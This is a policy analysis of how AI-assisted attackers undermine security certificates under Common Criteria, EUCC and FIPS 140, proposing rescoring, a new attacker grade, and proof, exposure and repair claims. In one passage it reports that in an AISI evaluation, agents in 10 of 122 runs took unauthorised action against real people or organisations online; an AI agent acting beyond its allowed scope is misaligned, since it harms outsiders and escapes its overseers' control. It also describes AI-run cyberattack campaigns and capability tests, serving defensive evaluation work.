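For a passport chip at AVA_VAN.5, the evaluator concludes that *m* is at least 31 on the smartcard scale. Researchers later add attacks to the list, and cheaper tools and published instructions reduce the scores of the attacks already on it. Both changes tend to lower *m(t)*, and little can raise it again. Nobody can know in advance when it will fall below 31.

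The chip in the earlier probing example passed with 32 points. Suppose the price of the machine used to probe it drops from €250,000 to €150,000. The machine then counts as specialised equipment instead of bespoke, which takes 2 points off finding the attack and 2 off repeating it. The total would fall to 28, and the same chip would fail at AVA_VAN.5. AI can have the same effect by replacing an attacker's time or skill.

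### The same grade in different years

A chip that got AVA_VAN.5 in 2016 and one that got it in 2026 both resisted attackers with High attack potential, but the laboratory testing the newer chip had to consider ten more years of published attacks. It also had to give fewer points for techniques that had since become routine. The newer certificate is therefore a stronger claim, although the grade is the same.

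The Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB), a committee of the countries that recognise each other's certificates, accepts in *Certificate validity* (2021) that certificates "can only be considered technically valid at their time of issuance", because nobody can predict how attack methods will develop. The CCDB leaves users to decide whether an older certificate is good enough for them.

A buyer comparing two certificates needs to know when each laboratory finished its evaluation. The expiry date is a poor guide because certification bodies can choose different lifetimes. For EUCC certificates, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which amended the scheme in December 2025, requires the certification report to give the evaluation date. After a review, the certificate's number still shows the year of the first certificate.

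### Expiry dates

Common Criteria certificates used to have no expiry date. Since June 2019 they have been valid for five years by default, which the CCDB describes as a balance between the needs of certification bodies and those of business. It calls this period "administrative validity". The period determines how long the product stays on the public list and is not an estimate of how long the product will resist attackers.

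FIPS 140 has had a similar rule since February 2017, when the validation program began moving modules to its Historical list five years after their latest validation (announced in NIST's *2016-2014 Notices*). Some newer certificates are "interim" and last two years, but a vendor can add three more years with a follow-up submission (*FIPS 140 validation*, from HCAI, California's health data agency).

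| Scheme | Usual lifetime | At the end | How to extend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria (international arrangement) | 5 years | the product moves to an archive list | reassessment, for another 5 years |
| EUCC | up to 5 years, or longer if the national authority agrees | the holder must stop advertising the product as certified | review, then a new certificate |
| FIPS 140 | 5 years, or 2 if interim | the module moves to the Historical list | new submission to the program |

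Expiry doesn't always stop people from buying a product. The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) certifies voting systems, many of which contain FIPS 140-2 modules that are now on the Historical list. Under *Use of “Historical” FIPS modules* (2026), the EAC decides case by case whether to accept a system with such a module, but it rejects any module whose validation has been revoked.

### Reassessment

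Reassessment is the only procedure that updates the claim about attackers without changing the product. A laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis, taking new attacks into account.

EUCC doesn't require a reassessment partway through a certificate's five years, but the holder can ask for one at any time, and a certification body can start a review itself if it has good reason. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues one with a later expiry date. If the product fails, the certification body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope.

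The European Commission requires the laboratory that did the original evaluation to do the reassessment too, reusing any results that still apply. This saves money, but a laboratory that missed a flaw once may well miss it again, as the EUCLEAK case suggests, so a different laboratory would be a better check.

National authorities also have to check at least 4% of EUCC certificates every year, and can ask for a reassessment of the products they select. They select by risk, so some products should be more likely to be checked than others. If they selected at random, at the 4% minimum, a certificate would have about an 18% chance of being checked during its five years (1 − 0.96⁵).

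### When someone finds a flaw

EUCC has a separate procedure for flaws that come to light after certification. The certificate holder, usually the developer, records the possible flaw and analyses its impact. Where applicable, it also calculates the attack potential and compares the result with the certificate's AVA_VAN grade. What happens next depends on the result:

- If the flaw takes more effort to exploit than the certificate covers, it is a residual vulnerability and the certificate stands.
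- If the flaw is within the bound and the holder can fix it, the holder proposes a remedy and the certification body reviews the certificate.
- If the flaw is within the bound and nobody can fix it, the certification body must withdraw the certificate.

A point or two can therefore decide whether a product keeps its certificate. By the rough scores given earlier, EUCLEAK would count as exploitable at AVA_VAN.5 with 25 or 30 points but as residual with 32. The certificate holder, which has the most to lose, does the first calculation, and it has to send the certification body a report only if its own analysis shows that the flaw probably affects the certificate. The certification body can ask for the underlying information, but only if it knows about the flaw.

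A residual vulnerability can also become exploitable later. The certificate holder must keep checking whether changes in the product's surroundings have made the flaw exploitable, and must monitor the assurance expressed in the certificate. National authorities must also consider the "evolving threat landscape". But the rules set no interval for recalculating an old score, so a flaw that scored 32 in 2024 could keep that score on file long after AI had made it easier to exploit.

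A certification body can suspend a certificate for up to 42 days while the holder deals with a problem, and the national authority can extend this to a year in total. During that time the holder must tell its customers and stop advertising the product as certified, but the certificate legally remains valid. Buyers can check a certificate's status on ENISA's website, and if the product has the EUCC label, its QR code links to the same kind of information.

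### Are old certificates rescored?

The smartcard scoring guidance changes as attacks do. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), the web page for the guidance, credits advice from an industry initiative on security certification and a group of hardware attack specialists under SOG-IS. ENISA updated the page in December 2025. Version 2 now applies, and version 1.2, dated April 2024, is in the archive.

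New guidance becomes binding only when the European Commission changes the law, and that step alone can take months. The Commission's *Draft Commission Implementing Regulation amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2025) went out for international comment in August 2025, and the final regulation took effect almost five months later, on 29 December.

Certification bodies don't rescore old certificates when the guidance changes. The European Commission applies a new version only to evaluations and reassessments that start after it takes effect. An evaluation that began the day before that date could finish in 2026 under version 1.2 and lead to a certificate that lasts until 2031. Eurosmart, the smartcard industry's association, had asked for a rule like this to avoid rework and inconsistent results. That is a reasonable argument for finishing a nearly complete evaluation under the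 old version, but it is not a reason for the resulting certificate to last as long as one issued under the newer guidance.

A newly found flaw is probably an exception, because the certificate holder has to score it with the guidance listed in the regulation. An old product's latest flaw could then be scored under version 2, even though all its other scores came from version 1.2.

### Certified or patched

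For software products, patches are a more immediate problem. Citrix NetScaler, which manages network traffic and remote access for organisations, has a certificate for version 13.1, build 37.241. If someone finds a flaw in that build, Citrix releases a fix as a new build, which the certificate doesn't cover because no laboratory has evaluated it. The buyer can keep the certified build with a known flaw or install the patched build without a certificate.

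Canada's Common Criteria programme makes this choice unusually visible. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which runs it, monitors certified products and publishes bulletins about flaws in them. It issued four about NetScaler between May and October 2026:

| Date of bulletin | Build with the fix | Certified? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | 37.262 | no |
| 26 August | 37.272 | no |
| 9 September | 37.277 | no |
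| 23 October | 37.282 | no |

Each time, the Centre advised users to install the fixed build and warned that that build had no certificate. It published two similar bulletins about a Cisco router. None of the six bulletins announces the withdrawal of a certificate.

The certified NetScaler build probably couldn't get a certificate today. Under the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Canadian Common Criteria Program Instructions* (2025), a product can't have known, unmitigated security-relevant flaws when it is certified. The Centre expects an evaluation to finish within six months. If Citrix had submitted the May build for evaluation on the day of the first bulletin, three newer fixes would have come out within that time.

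FIPS 140 modules have the same problem. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, updated 4 December 2026) confirms that a patched module is no longer the validated one. It still strongly recommends patching first and then sending the new version through an expedited validation. This is sensible advice, but until the new version is validated, NIST's validation program treats data that federal agencies encrypt with it as unprotected.

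The ordinary queue for validation can be long. sec-certs' *AWS Nitro Card Security Engine SSMAE* shows that an Amazon module spent at least 377 days on the program's list of modules in process, 301 of them waiting for a review to begin. A Fortinet module spent at least 348 days on the list (sec-certs' *FortiAP Access Points with FortiAP 7.4*), and an Intel module spent at least 341 (sec-certs' *Intel FNIC Control Plane Cryptographic Module*). These three may not be typical, and the expedited route for security fixes should be faster.

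The patched version is the better choice for most buyers, because a known flaw is a definite weakness and a small fix is unlikely to invalidate everything the laboratory checked. The certified version makes more sense when the flaw is in a function the buyer has switched off, or when a law or contract requires it.

### Keeping a certificate through a change

Common Criteria has a set of procedures called assurance continuity for products that change after certification. Under CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), the developer writes a report on what it changed and how this affects the evaluation evidence. The certification body then decides whether the change is minor or major. A minor change goes through maintenance, which extends the existing certificate to the new version, usually without new laboratory tests. A major change requires a re-evaluation, in which a laboratory tests the new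 version but reuses earlier results where it can. (CCDB issued a newer version of these rules in February 2024.)

Maintenance doesn't renew the claim about attackers. CCDB warns that maintenance considers only the effect of the developer's changes and ignores attack methods discovered since the original certificate. A product that went through maintenance last month may therefore depend on a four-year-old vulnerability analysis.

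In the EU, a fix for an exploitable flaw counts as a major change, so the most urgent patches get the slowest treatment, while a correction to the manual can go through maintenance. The slower treatment makes sense because a hurried fix can introduce new flaws. ENISA's *EUCC Guidelines on assurance continuity* (2025) give examples to help developers and certification bodies tell major changes from those that can go through maintenance.

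One way around the delay is to evaluate the developer's patching process in advance. In *Patch Management in ISO/IEC15408 & ISO/IEC18045* (2019), the Spanish testing company jtsec asked ISO to reopen its work on the subject because users had to choose between security and certification. ISO (2023) later published a patch management extension to Common Criteria, ISO/IEC TS 9569. Under this extension, the laboratory examines the first version of the product and the manufacturer's processes for maintaining it. ISO explains that the new requirements don't include tests of the final patched product. Each certification scheme decides how to use the results, according to SIS (2024), the Swedish standards institute.

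EUCC similarly lets a developer release a fix for a critical flaw immediately, if the laboratory checked the developer's patching process during certification. The developer must send the fix to the laboratory within five working days, and the re-evaluation takes place while customers are already using the fix. A major change that addresses a less serious flaw still goes through the ordinary review.

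This is a clear improvement for buyers, but until the re-evaluation is complete, their evidence for the patched version is that the developer has a sound process for making patches. Nobody independent has tried to break the patched version itself. Experience with the approach is still limited. The 2026 ICCC in Rome scheduled a talk by BSI and a laboratory on using the ISO method in practice, with "surprises" in the title.

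### How fast attackers and AI move

| Step | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| Life of a certificate | usually 5 years |
| From version 1.2 of the smartcard guidance to version 2 | about 20 months |
| Common Criteria evaluation in Canada | 6 months expected |
| Sending an EUCC emergency patch to the laboratory | 5 working days |
| First report of an exploited flaw under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours |

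AI companies release stronger models every few months. If they release one every four months, attackers will get 15 new models during a five-year certificate and five between two versions of the smartcard guidance. Model releases are only a rough measure of what attackers can do, but during 2026 the notable results went from completing CyBench to finding weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet.

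Attackers can exploit a flaw much sooner than a laboratory can evaluate the fix. Joyce testified that with AI, they sometimes do so before users can install the fix. Suppose attackers need a week to exploit a flaw after it becomes public, and a new evaluation takes six months. A buyer who waits for the certified fix then spends about 25 weeks using a product that attackers know how to break.

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, sets deadlines closer to the pace at which attackers work. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in its product, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. The duty applies whether or not the product has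 a certificate, even if the product was sold before the law took effect.

The 24 hours start only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the attacks, so the duty doesn't help with attacks that nobody has noticed. A report under the Act doesn't suspend or withdraw a certificate, but it could show that a score is outdated. If criminals are exploiting a flaw that the laboratory accepted as residual, either they are stronger than the attackers the certificate covers or the attack has become easier since the evaluation. The certification body would then have good reason to order a reassessment.

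## What would a certificate covering AI attackers need?

No certification body or standards committee appears to have publicly proposed a Common Criteria grade above High for AI attackers. To cover them, a scheme could keep today's grades and change how evaluators score attacks, or add a grade based on what AI systems can do. It could also stop grading attackers and certify things that depend less on an attacker's skill, such as proofs, limited exposure and fast repair.

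### Keep the grades and rescore attacks

The case for rescoring is that the grades already measure what buyers need to know, which is how much effort an attack takes. If AI reduces that effort, evaluators should lower the attack's score and keep the grades as they are. EU law and many protection profiles refer to the AVA_VAN grades, and none of that text would have to change. ENISA already revises its smartcard guidance as attacks develop.

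German evaluations have added machine learning to their list of attacks without changing the grades. BSI's *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cryptography* explains that neural networks are now very successful at side-channel analysis (working out a key from signals such as a chip's power use), especially when combined with expert knowledge. In a 2018 contest, a BSI team won two categories by using a neural network to recover an AES key from power measurements. In 2020 it adapted the same network to a cipher with special protection against such attacks, and won all the prizes awarded. BSI then wrote a guideline on testing resistance to machine-learning attacks as part of AIS 46, its guidance on evaluating side-channel resistance.

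Expertise is probably the factor that most needs new rules. In an earlier RAND study, people generally struggled with hacking tasks even with AI help. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the agents available by April 2026 made such attacks possible for many more people, including those without special expertise. A rule that gives 0 points for expertise to anyone with a public AI agent would have been wrong in 2025 but may be correct now, so the guidance would need a date and regular revision.

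Evaluators could score each attack twice, once for a human team and once for people using the best AI system they could plausibly get, and keep the lower total. They already do this with the special test samples that developers lend to laboratories.

But rescoring doesn't extend the scale, so certificates still don't cover Beyond High attacks. Evaluators also can't rescore an attack that nobody has thought of.

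### Add a grade above High

A chip whose easiest known attack scores exactly 31 points gets the same grade, AVA_VAN.5, as a chip that has withstood attacks by every AI system tried on it. A higher grade would let buyers tell the two apart and give developers a reason to build more resistant chips. To define that grade, a certification scheme would have to describe an AI attacker precisely enough for two laboratories to test against the same one.

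Naming a model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, is exact but will mean little to a buyer in three years. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a more general unit, the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete by itself, measured by how long they take a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the horizon for hacking tasks, at 80% reliability, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had put the doubling time at eight months. Newer models have since exceeded the projections.

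Over a five-year certificate, the horizon would grow about 180-fold if it doubled every eight months, and about 7,000-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months. The meaning of a grade that covered "the best AI system available" would therefore keep changing, so the grade would have to specify a horizon and a date instead.

There are other ways to describe the attacker. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) discusses AI systems that can automate hacking campaigns lasting months, and suggests they could arrive within years. That description is easy to understand but hard to test. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a hypothetical model by the hardest benchmark task it can solve consistently. It then estimates how often a particular kind of attacker using that model would succeed at one step of an attack, allowing for the time people spend correcting the model's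 mistakes. This estimate connects a test result to a real attack.

The unit also has to cover the software around the model, which Anthropic expects to become the main difference between attackers. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, the attackers used about as many techniques as medium-risk groups. Anthropic still gave them its maximum risk score because an AI agent ran the stages of the attack.

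The computing budget matters as much. AISI's horizon assumes a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in a later AISI test used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. That run cost $168, compared with a median of $429 for GPT-6 Astra on the same task. A certificate with a fixed dollar limit therefore covers less and less of what attackers can do.

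A table for the new grade could replace each maximum in the general Common Criteria table with an open-ended quantity:

| Factor | Where the general table stops | What the new grade would state |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | multiple experts, 8 points | time horizon at 80% reliability, the software around the model, and the date |
| Computing | multiple bespoke equipment, 9 points | total cost, or tokens used by a named model |
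| Parallel work | no such factor | number of agents, and whether they share what they learn |
| Time | over six months, 19 points | calendar time, up to the working life of the product |
| Knowledge | critical information, 11 points | finished software, source code, or source code and design documents |
| Access | over a month or a hundred copies, 10 points | number of copies, or number of requests over the network |

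Money is easy to score without a maximum. If every tenfold increase above $1,000 added 5 points, an attack that cost $1 million would score 15 and one that cost $1 billion would score 30. AI systems often fail and try again, so the right figure is the average cost of one success:

*cost per success = c / p*

Here *c* is the cost of one run and *p* is the chance that it works. A $168 run that works one time in a hundred costs $16,800 per success and scores about 6 points.

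The grade should set separate limits for capability and money until someone measures how far money can replace capability. Adding points for the two together would be a mistake, because a weak system may never find an attack however long it runs.

### What a failed search shows

A laboratory would need an AI system at least as strong as the strongest attacker the certificate covers, without the safeguards that make commercial models refuse to carry out attacks. It would also have to show that its search for flaws works, for example by planting known flaws in a copy of the product and counting how many the search finds. If the search finds 18 of 20 planted flaws, its failure to find a real one is some evidence that the product is secure, but that failure would mean little if the search had found only four. Even finding all 20 wouldn't show that the search can detect kinds of flaws that nobody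 knew how to plant.

These searches are dangerous to run. In a July 2026 AISI evaluation, agents were given a security challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. A laboratory would need to cut its agents off from outside networks and check that the barrier holds.

The scheme also needs a rule for how many failed runs are enough. Suppose every run has the same chance *p* of breaking the product. An attacker who can afford *N* runs then succeeds with this probability:

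*P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ*

If the scheme wants 95% confidence that *P* is at most 5%, the number of failed runs the laboratory needs is

*n = N × ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58N*

The laboratory must therefore spend about 58 times as much as the attacker it wants to rule out. At $168 a run, ruling out an attacker with $10,000 takes about 3,500 runs and costs about $580,000. Ruling out one with $1 million would cost $58 million. For comparison, *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) used 400 runs.

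The rule assumes that runs are independent and that the attacker uses the same system as the laboratory. Agents that share notes may do better than the same number working alone, so the laboratory would have to test teams if the claim covers them.

### When the claim should end

AI progress is irregular and a fixed expiry date can come too late, so the grade would also need to specify events that end the claim early. The simplest is a change in the product. Another is a large fall in the price of computing, since it lets an attacker exceed the tested effort for the same money.

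To track AI capability, the certification body could keep a set of reference targets that the laboratory's AI system had failed to break. If a newer system broke one, every product certified using the older system would be retested. This would catch a sudden improvement that a fixed retesting schedule would miss, but only if someone runs the new system on the targets and publishes the result.

### A sample claim

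Here is how a certificate for a network gateway might read, with invented numbers:

*Version 4.2 of the gateway, set up as its security target describes, does not reveal its administrator key to anyone who attacks it over the network using AI systems with a time horizon of up to 40 hours and up to $10,000 of computing at December 2026 prices, and who has the finished software but not the source code. The laboratory ran 3,500 searches at this strength, and none succeeded. The claim ends on 1 June 2027, or earlier if AISI reports a public system with a longer horizon.*

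| Clause | Can anyone check it? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| version and set-up | yes | patched versions and careless set-ups |
| "does not reveal its administrator key" | a successful attack would disprove it | attacks that shut the gateway down or read traffic without the key |
| "over the network" | yes | stolen gateways and bribed staff |
| "AI systems with a time horizon of up to 40 hours" | only for the systems the laboratory used | systems with the same horizon but different strengths |
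| "up to $10,000 of computing" | yes, at the stated prices | later price cuts, and attackers with stolen or idle computers |
| "not the source code" | yes, when the laboratory tests | a later leak, or an AI system that reconstructs the code |
| "3,500 searches … none succeeded" | yes, from the laboratory's records | attacks the searching system couldn't find |
| end date and early ending | the date, yes | stronger systems that nobody has announced |

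The clause about the time horizon is the weakest. It covers every system up to a certain horizon, but the laboratory can test only a few, and two systems with the same horizon may differ in their strengths, with one better at analysing network protocols and the other at cryptography. The certification body could name the tested systems instead, which would make the clause as checkable as the rest. But the certificate would then only report the results of tests from a particular date, and attackers could use other systems.

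The last clause has a similar problem because some strong systems aren't public. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* reports that when Anthropic announced in April 2026 what Claude Mythos Preview could do, it chose not to release the model publicly. Until that announcement, a rule based only on public systems would have missed the model.

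### Testing for an attacker stronger than the tester

The main difficulty with a new grade is that a failed search by today's AI systems is little evidence that a stronger system would also fail. AISI's latest test, described in *AISI's Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), shows how large the gap between systems can be. It used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that had gone through a security design review and contained no deliberate way in. AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the architecture.

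Each model started with a connection to the network but no account, and had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password from the network's research section. Zorz reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

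If a laboratory had certified this network after 100 failed runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, it could have said with 95% confidence that Sol's success rate was below 3%. By the same kind of calculation, GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is at least 78%, which more runs by Sol could not have revealed. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

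The network was easier to attack than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network, one Windows protection was off, and nobody was watching for intruders. But the older model presumably faced the same conditions and still failed. The router also supports the general point, since the designers hadn't meant to leave that weakness. Zero Energy is a network, not a certified product, and progress against chips may be less abrupt, but a certification body would need evidence of that before relying on it.

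### Giving evaluators more than attackers get

One reply is that a laboratory can make up for a weaker AI system by giving it more access and time. At the higher grades, evaluators already have some of this advantage because they see source code and design documents.

In *A Systematic Appraisal of Side Channel Evaluation Strategies*, Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues discuss starting an evaluation with a worst-case attacker. This attacker knows the source code, controls the inputs, and knows the secret keys and random numbers while learning how the device behaves. The attacker can also switch off the device's defences where the design allows it. The evaluator demonstrates an attack under these conditions if possible, then removes the advantages one at a time and works out how much harder the attack becomes. Azouaoui and colleagues argue that this is a more stable starting point than the "best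 practical adversary", because what counts as practical changes over time.

They illustrate the method with a protected version of the AES cipher from France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. Preliminary tests had found no sign of a leak in up to 100,000 measurements. Researchers then attacked each defence separately, using the source code and, during preparation, the key and random numbers. With fewer than 2,000 measurements and a few thousand euros of equipment, they narrowed the 128-bit key to fewer than 2³² possibilities, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all. The attack was much harder without this knowledge.

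Access to source code could also make the 58-to-1 rule practical. If source code makes each run 20 times as likely to succeed, the laboratory needs only about three times as many runs as the attacker. The laboratory could use planted flaws to estimate that factor for each type of product.

This reply works best for attacks that today's systems could recognise if they had enough information. It doesn't cover attacks they wouldn't understand even with the source code. The advantage of having the source code also disappears if the product is open source, and it shrinks as AI gets better at reverse engineering.

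### Leaving a safety margin

A certification body could build in a safety margin, as engineers do when they design bridges to carry more than the heaviest expected load. It might test with a system that has a 40-hour horizon and claim resistance only to systems with a horizon of up to 10 hours. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, attackers would use up that fourfold margin in just over nine months. A five-year certificate would need a margin of about 7,000-fold, and no laboratory could test with a margin that large.

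A margin of several months would still be useful if laboratories got strong systems before criminals did. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that frontier capabilities are concentrated in a few models, but that the gap is narrowing as open-source models improve. A certificate could cover attackers who have to wait for public models, but not a government or company that already has the newest model.

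The comparison with bridges fails for new kinds of attack. Doubling a lorry's weight roughly doubles the load on the bridge, but a new idea can suddenly make an attack that seemed impossible feasible with little computing power, as happened to the encryption method SIKE in 2022. No safety margin in computing power or time protects against such a change.

### Certify proofs, exposure or repair

A scheme could avoid the difficulty by certifying facts that stay true no matter who is attacking. A proof certificate might state that no sequence of network messages can make a device output its key, if the processor works as specified and the device has no other connections. Of the claims discussed here, only this kind could cover a superhuman attacker, as long as its assumptions hold. The evaluator would look for false assumptions, since even one can let an attacker in, as happened with the Wi-Fi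 handshake.

A claim about exposure states a limit on what an attacker can try or gain. Suppose a device uses a random six-digit code and locks permanently after ten wrong guesses. Anyone who has to guess the code has a one in 100,000 chance of success, however intelligent they are. The evaluator must then check that the counter for wrong guesses works. The login system in the CEM's example also had a lock, but the attacker got round it by waiting five minutes. A certificate could also state that each device has its own key, so that breaking one device doesn't break the rest.

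CERT-EU's first recommendation for defending against AI is to reduce the attack surface, the parts of a system that attackers can reach. Exposure claims would reward developers for doing this, but a buyer would learn little from them about how well the parts that must stay reachable would withstand an attack.

Under a repair claim, the certificate would cover what happens after someone finds a flaw. The developer might have to show that a fix for an exploited flaw reaches 95% of devices within 72 hours. This addresses a weakness, since the European Commission warns that AI is improving faster at finding flaws than at fixing them. The Commission plans a competition to develop AI systems that help with repairs.

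Publishing a fix can also help attackers. Gaetano Cavarretta and Massimiliano Orazi of Italy's cybersecurity agency, ACN, point out in ICCC's *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products* (2026) that attackers can use AI to compare the old and new versions of a program within minutes. If this gives them a working attack after an hour, a device that installs the fix after 72 hours is exposed to it for 71 hours. Fast repair doesn't help against attacks nobody has noticed, and it can't recover stolen data or fix a chip that doesn't accept updates.

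For networked software, claims about exposure and repair would probably help buyers more than a new attacker grade, because those claims remain useful after an attack succeeds. For chips that can't be patched, rescoring and worst-case testing look more promising.

### What people have proposed

Public proposals so far mostly concern products that contain AI, or evaluators who use it. ACN gave two of the most relevant talks at the International Common Criteria Conference in Rome. In one, *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026), Mirko Malacario asked whether it still makes sense to certify products in the same way. Malacario's answer, which is closest to rescoring, was an "evolutionary, not a replacement, perspective" in which people's roles and the certification process change gradually.

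Cavarretta and Orazi were more worried. In a talk about risks to certification, they argued that developers who use AI are building products too complex for human evaluators to analyse with the resources of a normal evaluation. If so, laboratories will need AI even to maintain today's grades. The talk's description doesn't include a new class of attacker.

Cisco's contributions were about modernising the process. Besides Matt Fussa's keynote, the ICCC (2026) programme lists a talk by Ryan Nottingham and Kristy Knowles on removing bottlenecks in EUCC and Cyber Resilience Act work. All three approaches need frequent retesting, which faster evaluations would make more realistic. A speaker from the chip maker NXP proposed moving from "certify before patching" to managing risk over a product's life, which resembles a repair claim. None of the talk titles mentions a grade above High.

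Two draft standards sound as if they cover AI attackers but don't. *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's Liaison Statement* (2026), from the committee responsible for Common Criteria, describes both:

- ISO/IEC 25959 will contain an attack potential table for image recognition based on deep learning, such as face recognition and self-driving cars.
- ISO/IEC 26160 will extend Common Criteria and the CEM so that evaluators can assess a product's AI functions.

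Both standards deal with AI inside the product. Suppose a border gate uses a camera to recognise faces. ISO/IEC 25959 should help the evaluator score an attack that fools the camera with a specially printed pattern. Neither standard deals with an attacker who uses an AI agent to find a flaw in the gate's ordinary network software.

The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because an attacker could use AI to design the printed pattern. The ISO/IEC 25959 editors are developing realistic attack scenarios, including corrupting a model's training data and extracting information from the model. They are also looking at language models and AI agents, according to ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026). They are already writing a new scoring table, so they could add a rule for attackers who use AI. The project was still a working draft in March 2026.

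Other plans have the same focus. ANSSI and a French laboratory presented a proposal in Rome for evaluating products that include AI, and another speaker presented a protection profile for AI systems. *CCUF's Liaison Statement* (2026), from the Common Criteria users' forum, lists AI only as an emerging area that might get its own technical group. GlobalPlatform's work on software attacks is more relevant to AI attackers. According to O'Donoghue, its aims include a way to rate flaws that evaluators can't show to be exploitable, which would matter if AI systems report far more possible flaws than laboratories can test.

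### Who would run it

It would make sense for different organizations to measure AI attackers and test products. A public institute such as AISI could measure what AI systems can do and publish the attacker levels. Laboratories would then test products against those levels, much as US nuclear plants prepare for attackers that a regulator describes. This way, a laboratory paid by a product's developer would have no say in how strong the attacker is.

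The EU is building parts of such an arrangement for other purposes. The European Commission plans to support an EU centre in 2027 for evaluating AI models, including their hacking abilities. The centre "will not be a conformity assessment body", so it won't certify anything. The Commission also wants a shared platform where organisations can test AI for defence. They would use their own model accounts, pay their own costs and follow common confidentiality rules.

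Laboratories would first need access to the strongest models. The Commission complains that AI companies decide who gets access, often without clear criteria, and that many of these decisions are made outside Europe. It planned to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how companies should give European organisations access, including what to do if a company or foreign government withdraws it. The guidance won't be binding. Its examples of eligible organisations include cybersecurity providers but not certification laboratories. A laboratory that lost access halfway through an evaluation might be unable to finish it at the promised strength.

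Hosted models also make results hard to repeat. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), a study that used commercial models, acknowledges that changes to these services limit exact repetition of its tests. ICCC's *Real-World Applications of AI in Common Criteria (for Labs and Vendors)* (2026) points out that Common Criteria places high demands on reproducibility. A second laboratory can easily check a successful attack by running it, but a certificate would depend on a failed search, which is much harder to check once the model has changed. Laboratories could avoid this problem by keeping copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download, but their searches would be weaker.

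Buyers need to know which AI systems the laboratory used, how long they ran and how many planted flaws they found, but the records behind those figures contain the developer's source code and perhaps details of residual vulnerabilities. A certification body could publish the figures and keep the records confidential. If an AI system found a new kind of attack, the body would also have to warn the developers of similar products without revealing the attack to criminals.

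Such a certificate may be too expensive for most products. By the 58-to-1 rule, a search that covers an attacker with only $10,000 costs about $580,000. If new models meant repeating the search every four months, five years of testing would cost nearly $9 million, not including staff. Better access and cheaper models would both reduce the cost, though cheaper models would also help attackers. A government might pay to test a few widely used chips or code libraries, since a flaw in one of them affects many products.

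The certificates would also need to be recognized in other countries. More than 30 countries take part in Common Criteria, according to Biometric Update's *The International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC)*. Their recognition arrangement mostly covers certificates only up to EAL2, so a new top grade would count for much less abroad until governments agreed on common tests. Some governments would have to trust searches by models that their own laboratories can't use. A shared set of reference targets and planted flaws would help, because a country without the model could still check how well the model had performed on them.
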